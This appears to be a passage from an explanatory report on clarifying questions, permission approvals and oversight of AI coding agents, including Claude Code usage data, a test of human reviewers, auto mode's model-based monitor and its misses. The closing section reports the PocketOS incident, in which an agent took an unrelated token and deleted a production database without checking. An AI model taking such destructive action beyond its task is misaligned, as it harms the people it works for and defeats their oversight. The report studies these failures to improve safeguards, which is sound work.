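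Stronger models asked better questions but gained little from them. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA asked 36.7% of the needed questions, compared with 15.1% when a prompt simply let the model ask. The share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. GPT-5.5 may often have guessed correctly what the user wanted, so many of the "needed" questions may have had little value. It may also have written faulty code after getting the right answer.

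Edwards and Schuster's separate agent did less well in the same experiment, asking only 17–33% of the needed questions with the four models tested. A missing error message in a problem report may be easier to notice than an unusual input that nobody mentioned.

When a mistake is easy to undo, the agent can also act first and report its guesses afterwards. Fang and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code that does this. In one demonstration, Claude Code was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python package. It reported that it had finished, but Brotli needed a newer version of another package than the minimum the project allowed. The add-on listed this among five decisions for the developer to review. Reviewing decisions afterwards works for unreleased code, but it would be too late for a refund.

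### When the agent doesn't notice the gap

An agent won't ask about something it doesn't know is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four kinds of agent software on 48 tasks, making the goal, the context or the rules vague or absent. An unclear goal lowered the completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear context, such as uncertainty about which data source to use, added about 67,000 tokens per run.

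When rules were unclear, task completion fell by only two points, but compliance with the rules fell by 73. The tests counted violations of rules the agent had never seen, so this drop mostly shows how much compliance depends on stating the rules. The results also show why questions may not help. An agent without a goal can't get far, so it has a reason to ask, but an agent that lacks a rule can finish the task without noticing anything wrong.

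Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate the effect of an answer, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would have helped the agents finish a good deal of the unfinished work but would not have prevented most rule violations. A shop should therefore put its rules in the prompt or enforce them in software.

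Vague information can be worse than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made a confident wrong guess when given a phrase like "the file", while deleting the detail could make the gap obvious. Without answers to clarifying questions, the agents in *AM-Bench* did worse with a missing goal than with a vague one, but the estimated effect of answers reversed that order.

Deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, rarely ask users to clarify unclear requests. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed three kinds of detail from research questions: scope, technical terms, and preferences about the answer. They classified each response by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or gave no sign of noticing the missing detail. The table covers one of their three benchmarks, ResearchQA,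 with all three kinds of detail removed. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the reports met the needs expressed in the original question.

| Agent | Asked (%) | Stated an assumption (%) | No sign of noticing (%) | Score, full question | Score, details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 | 79.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 | 61.0 | 21.5 |
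| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 | 84.0 | 33.4 |

On DeepResearch Bench, another of the benchmarks, DR Tulu stated an assumption about half the time but still asked in only 1% of runs.

The share of citations that supported the reports' claims didn't change significantly, so a reader who checked the sources would not have noticed the problem. One question was about using a nebulized drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the report dealt mainly with bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42.

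In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports whose agent hadn't noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed mainly the larger gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong. The difference therefore doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm. A stated assumption also lets the reader see what the agent guessed, a benefit the scores don't measure.

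### Training agents to ask

CLEAT trains an agent to ask by measuring what its questions are worth. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the software runs the rest of the task several times after asking a particular question. It also runs the task several times while leaving the agent to proceed as it likes, which may include questions of its own. The value of the question is

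g = Q − V

where Q is the average result with the question and V the average result without it. If the benchmark charges for questions, both results include the charge.

A small controller learns to predict g, and the same runs train the agent to use the answers. When the system is in use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is positive. Otherwise the agent continues by itself.

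CLEAT keeps collecting new comparisons during training because the value of a question changes as the agent learns. An agent needs to ask less as it gets better at guessing, but it also gains more from answers as it learns to use them. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests, and it led the next best method by 13.2 points in travel planning. CLEAT needs a simulator that can replay a conversation with the same hidden goal, so a shop couldn't use it to train an agent directly on live customers.

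CLEAT assumes that the user can answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) made the user's ability to answer part of the training. They removed information from SWE-bench Verified reports, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages appeared to matter more than descriptions of what the program should do, though the sample was too small to be certain.

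They then trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks its questions before a separate agent starts coding. Training rewarded questions about information that affects success and questions that a user could plausibly answer. For example, a user can say what address appears in an error message but probably can't describe the internal state of the program's cache. The coding agent solved 36.8% of the problems whether CLARITI or GPT-5 asked the questions, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

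### Simulated users and the price of an interruption

Simulated users are unusually helpful because they reply at once, don't lose patience, and know everything in the original request. In Matsnev's tests, any question about an unclear task revealed the whole request, so a badly worded question worked as well as a good one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer, but they acknowledge that a real user may know more or less than the report contains.

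Real users may not know what they want until they see a result. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers revised a question after reading an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the original. The researchers might not have thought of some of those details if an agent had asked at the start.

SWE-INTERACT, a coding test from Scale Labs, is closer to this situation. Its simulated user starts with vague instructions, inspects the agent's work, and adds requirements along the way. The best models solved about 50% of the tasks when they had all the instructions at the start, but only 25% when the user revealed them gradually. Asking questions at the start can't fully prepare an agent for a user like this.

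Few of these experiments penalize the agent for taking up the user's time. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs didn't, but one of their tests shows how a penalty would matter. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, or that the user was waiting to answer questions. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, it asked the busy user 124 questions, which raised its average progress on the tasks by 16.7 percentage points, and the waiting user 266, which raised it by 25.6 points.

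Over 300 runs, 16.7 points is about 50 completed tasks, or one task for every 2.5 questions. The other 142 questions added the equivalent of about 27 more tasks, or one for every 5.3 questions. Those 142 questions were therefore worth asking only if a completed task is worth more than about five interruptions.

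## Claude Code: questions, approvals and interruptions in real use

Claude Code is a coding agent that Anthropic released in 2025. It edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and every interruption takes up the user's time. Anthropic's records show how often the agent stops and how often people step in. They contain much less evidence about whether the people who review its actions catch its mistakes, and a controlled test from 2026 suggests that reviewers usually don't.

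### Four ways into the loop

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to move a web shop's customer records to a new database. If the developer has selected plan mode, the agent first explores the code and presents a plan for the developer to approve or reject.

While planning, the agent may find that either of two databases would work. It can then call a tool that shows the developer a multiple-choice question. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, the agent can call this tool at any point, and the loop waits until the developer answers.

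Once work begins, the developer may also have to approve individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The developer can approve the action, reject it with a reason, or suggest something else. The developer can also interrupt the agent at any time.

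The model chooses whether to ask a question, but Claude Code requests permission whenever an action falls under a rule that requires it, however confident the model is. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code enforces these rules and the model doesn't. An instruction in the prompt only affects what the model tries to do. If the developer writes "ask me before deleting anything", the model may still fail to ask, while a permission rule would stop the deletion. Claude Code also requires plan approval once the user has selected plan mode.

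### How often people and the agent stop the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest are single tool calls from other companies' agents that run on Claude.

A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

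The researchers had Claude read 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons the turns ended. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share (%) | Why people interrupted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21 | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
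| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | They had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12 | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7 |
| To get approval before an action | 11 | To change the requirements | 5 |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were about the kind of gap that most clarification benchmarks create by deleting details from a request. Claude stopped much more often to let the user choose between several workable approaches.

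People also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. They may have wanted automatic approval from the start, or given Claude harder tasks that needed more correction. Manual approval was the default at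 the time, so some users may have just taken a while to change the setting.

Claude asked for clarification more often as tasks got harder, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The study also reports that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it, and that its questions increased faster with difficulty than their interruptions did.

### What the counts leave out

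Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some calibration about its own uncertainty. The evidence for this is weak, because complex tasks involve more actions. An agent that asked a question after every twenty actions, regardless of its confidence, would also ask more often on complex tasks. The study recorded neither Claude's confidence in each decision nor whether the decision was right.

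Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may be asking unnecessary questions, and that plan mode and other features could affect how often it asks. The data also don't show what happened when Claude could have asked but didn't. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, and a question might have prevented some of those interruptions. This is only partial evidence, because users don't interrupt over wrong guesses they haven't noticed.

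Anthropic was also studying its own product and used its own model to classify the records. The researchers could not check the conversations by hand because of privacy restrictions, but they validated the classifications on internal data where they could. They found that for tool calls from other companies' agents, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the reported 73% of those calls with a person in the loop is an upper limit.

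Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, again with a model as classifier. On average, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions. The average was 12 in sessions where the user seemed to be an expert at the task, compared with five for novices.

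Approving a plan therefore involves people at the stage where they already make most of the decisions. They also seem to take plans more seriously than permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of its permission requests. A rejection suggests that the user read the plan, though they may have preferred another design rather than caught a mistake.

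### Whether reviewers catch dangerous commands

Approving 97% of requests isn't necessarily careless, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to give them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

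The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up.

But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's proposals without checking them properly, may explain some of the rest. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so developers working on a live system may well do better than 13.6%. The rules for setting an escalation threshold from costs depend on the reviewer usually being right, which needs testing first for requests like these.

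Developers' own accounts also suggest that they don't check actions very carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, most of them Claude Code users. Asked about seven types of action, including reading passwords and running destructive commands, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

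A code review can't make up for this, because an agent can delete a database or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they can't say what caused it.

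In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of code next to the originals, were less likely to approve actions without checking them. This held for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. The survey can't show that reading diffs makes people careful, though seeing a change does make it easier to check.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, notes that products usually show diffs with file edits, while a request to run a command typically shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, gives the example of a developer who approves "python3 setup.py" and thereby approves whatever code that file contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the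 user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it. Some reports involved both.

People may also approve requests because they are in a hurry. Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey, described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a user trusts the agent with that kind of action. Software that learns from such a record may skip a check the user would have wanted.

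People do notice when an agent is going in the wrong direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands are presumably rarer, but they also take effect faster. Someone watching the agent has time to interrupt a misunderstanding that develops over several minutes, but hardly any time to stop a single call that deletes something.

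### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users were accepting 93% of requests, and that many avoided the requests by turning off permission checks altogether. It also explains that running the agent in a sealed-off environment is safer, but somebody has to configure that environment for every new capability.

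Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to the second model unless a narrow rule already allows them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence it to approve an action. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and reasons about the action only if that decision was to block it.

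Adding the second stage brings the usual trade-off of fewer false alarms but more misses. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together would have blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from about 7% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

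In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Part of the difficulty is interpreting what the user agreed to, and more doubt about the agent's competence wouldn't resolve that.

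When the second model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. It escalates based on a count of failures and uses no confidence score, much as OpenAI recommends for agents that have failed too many times.

The second model did far better than the paid testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands with no decline over a session. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the model alone, so human review would have added almost nothing.

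Data from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and they depend heavily on the cases tested. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense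 only if reviewers give those few requests more attention than the testers gave theirs.

### The PocketOS deletion

The loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 involved a different product, Cursor, running one of Anthropic's models. The incident is unusually well documented because both the customer and the cloud provider published accounts.

According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider, Railway. For that it needed an access token, a kind of password for software. It found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command to delete the volume, which held the production database, the live one that customers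 depended on.

Asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it hadn't checked. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation, which isn't wholly reliable. The model generated the explanation after the deletion, so it doesn't establish how confident the agent was when it sent the command. If the agent was confident, a threshold on its stated confidence wouldn't have stopped the deletion.

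Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog. This account agrees with Crane's on the main events but differs over the token. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that Crane's had the widest access possible.

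Several checks could have prevented the loss.

| Moment | Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The credentials don't match | The agent asks the user | It decided to delete a volume |
| The agent finds a token | The token works only for web addresses | It gave access to the whole account |
| Before the command | The agent looks up what the volume is used for | By its own account, it didn't |
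| The command arrives | Railway asks for confirmation | Railway's software carried it out at once |
| After the command | Railway delays the deletion so that someone can undo it | The delay applied on its website but not to commands like this one |

The first check depended on the agent choosing to stop and ask. Missing credentials accounted for 12% of Claude Code's stops in Anthropic's study, so the situation was not unusual. The agent's prompt also contained rules against destructive actions that nobody had requested, but nothing forced the model to follow them.

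The decisive gap was that neither the agent's software nor Railway's made the agent wait for a person to confirm a permanent deletion. Crane argues that such a confirmation must require something an agent can't do by itself, such as replying to a text message.

Even then, a developer in the middle of a staging task could easily have approved the command, because it identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to indicate that it held live data. Most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were plainly dangerous. A useful request would have included a warning that the volume contained the production database and that the deletion was permanent.

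PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. It also changed its software so that every deletion, including one ordered by an agent, now takes 48 hours to become final. This gives PocketOS two days to notice a mistaken deletion, even if the agent didn't doubt itself and no reviewer caught the mistake beforehand.
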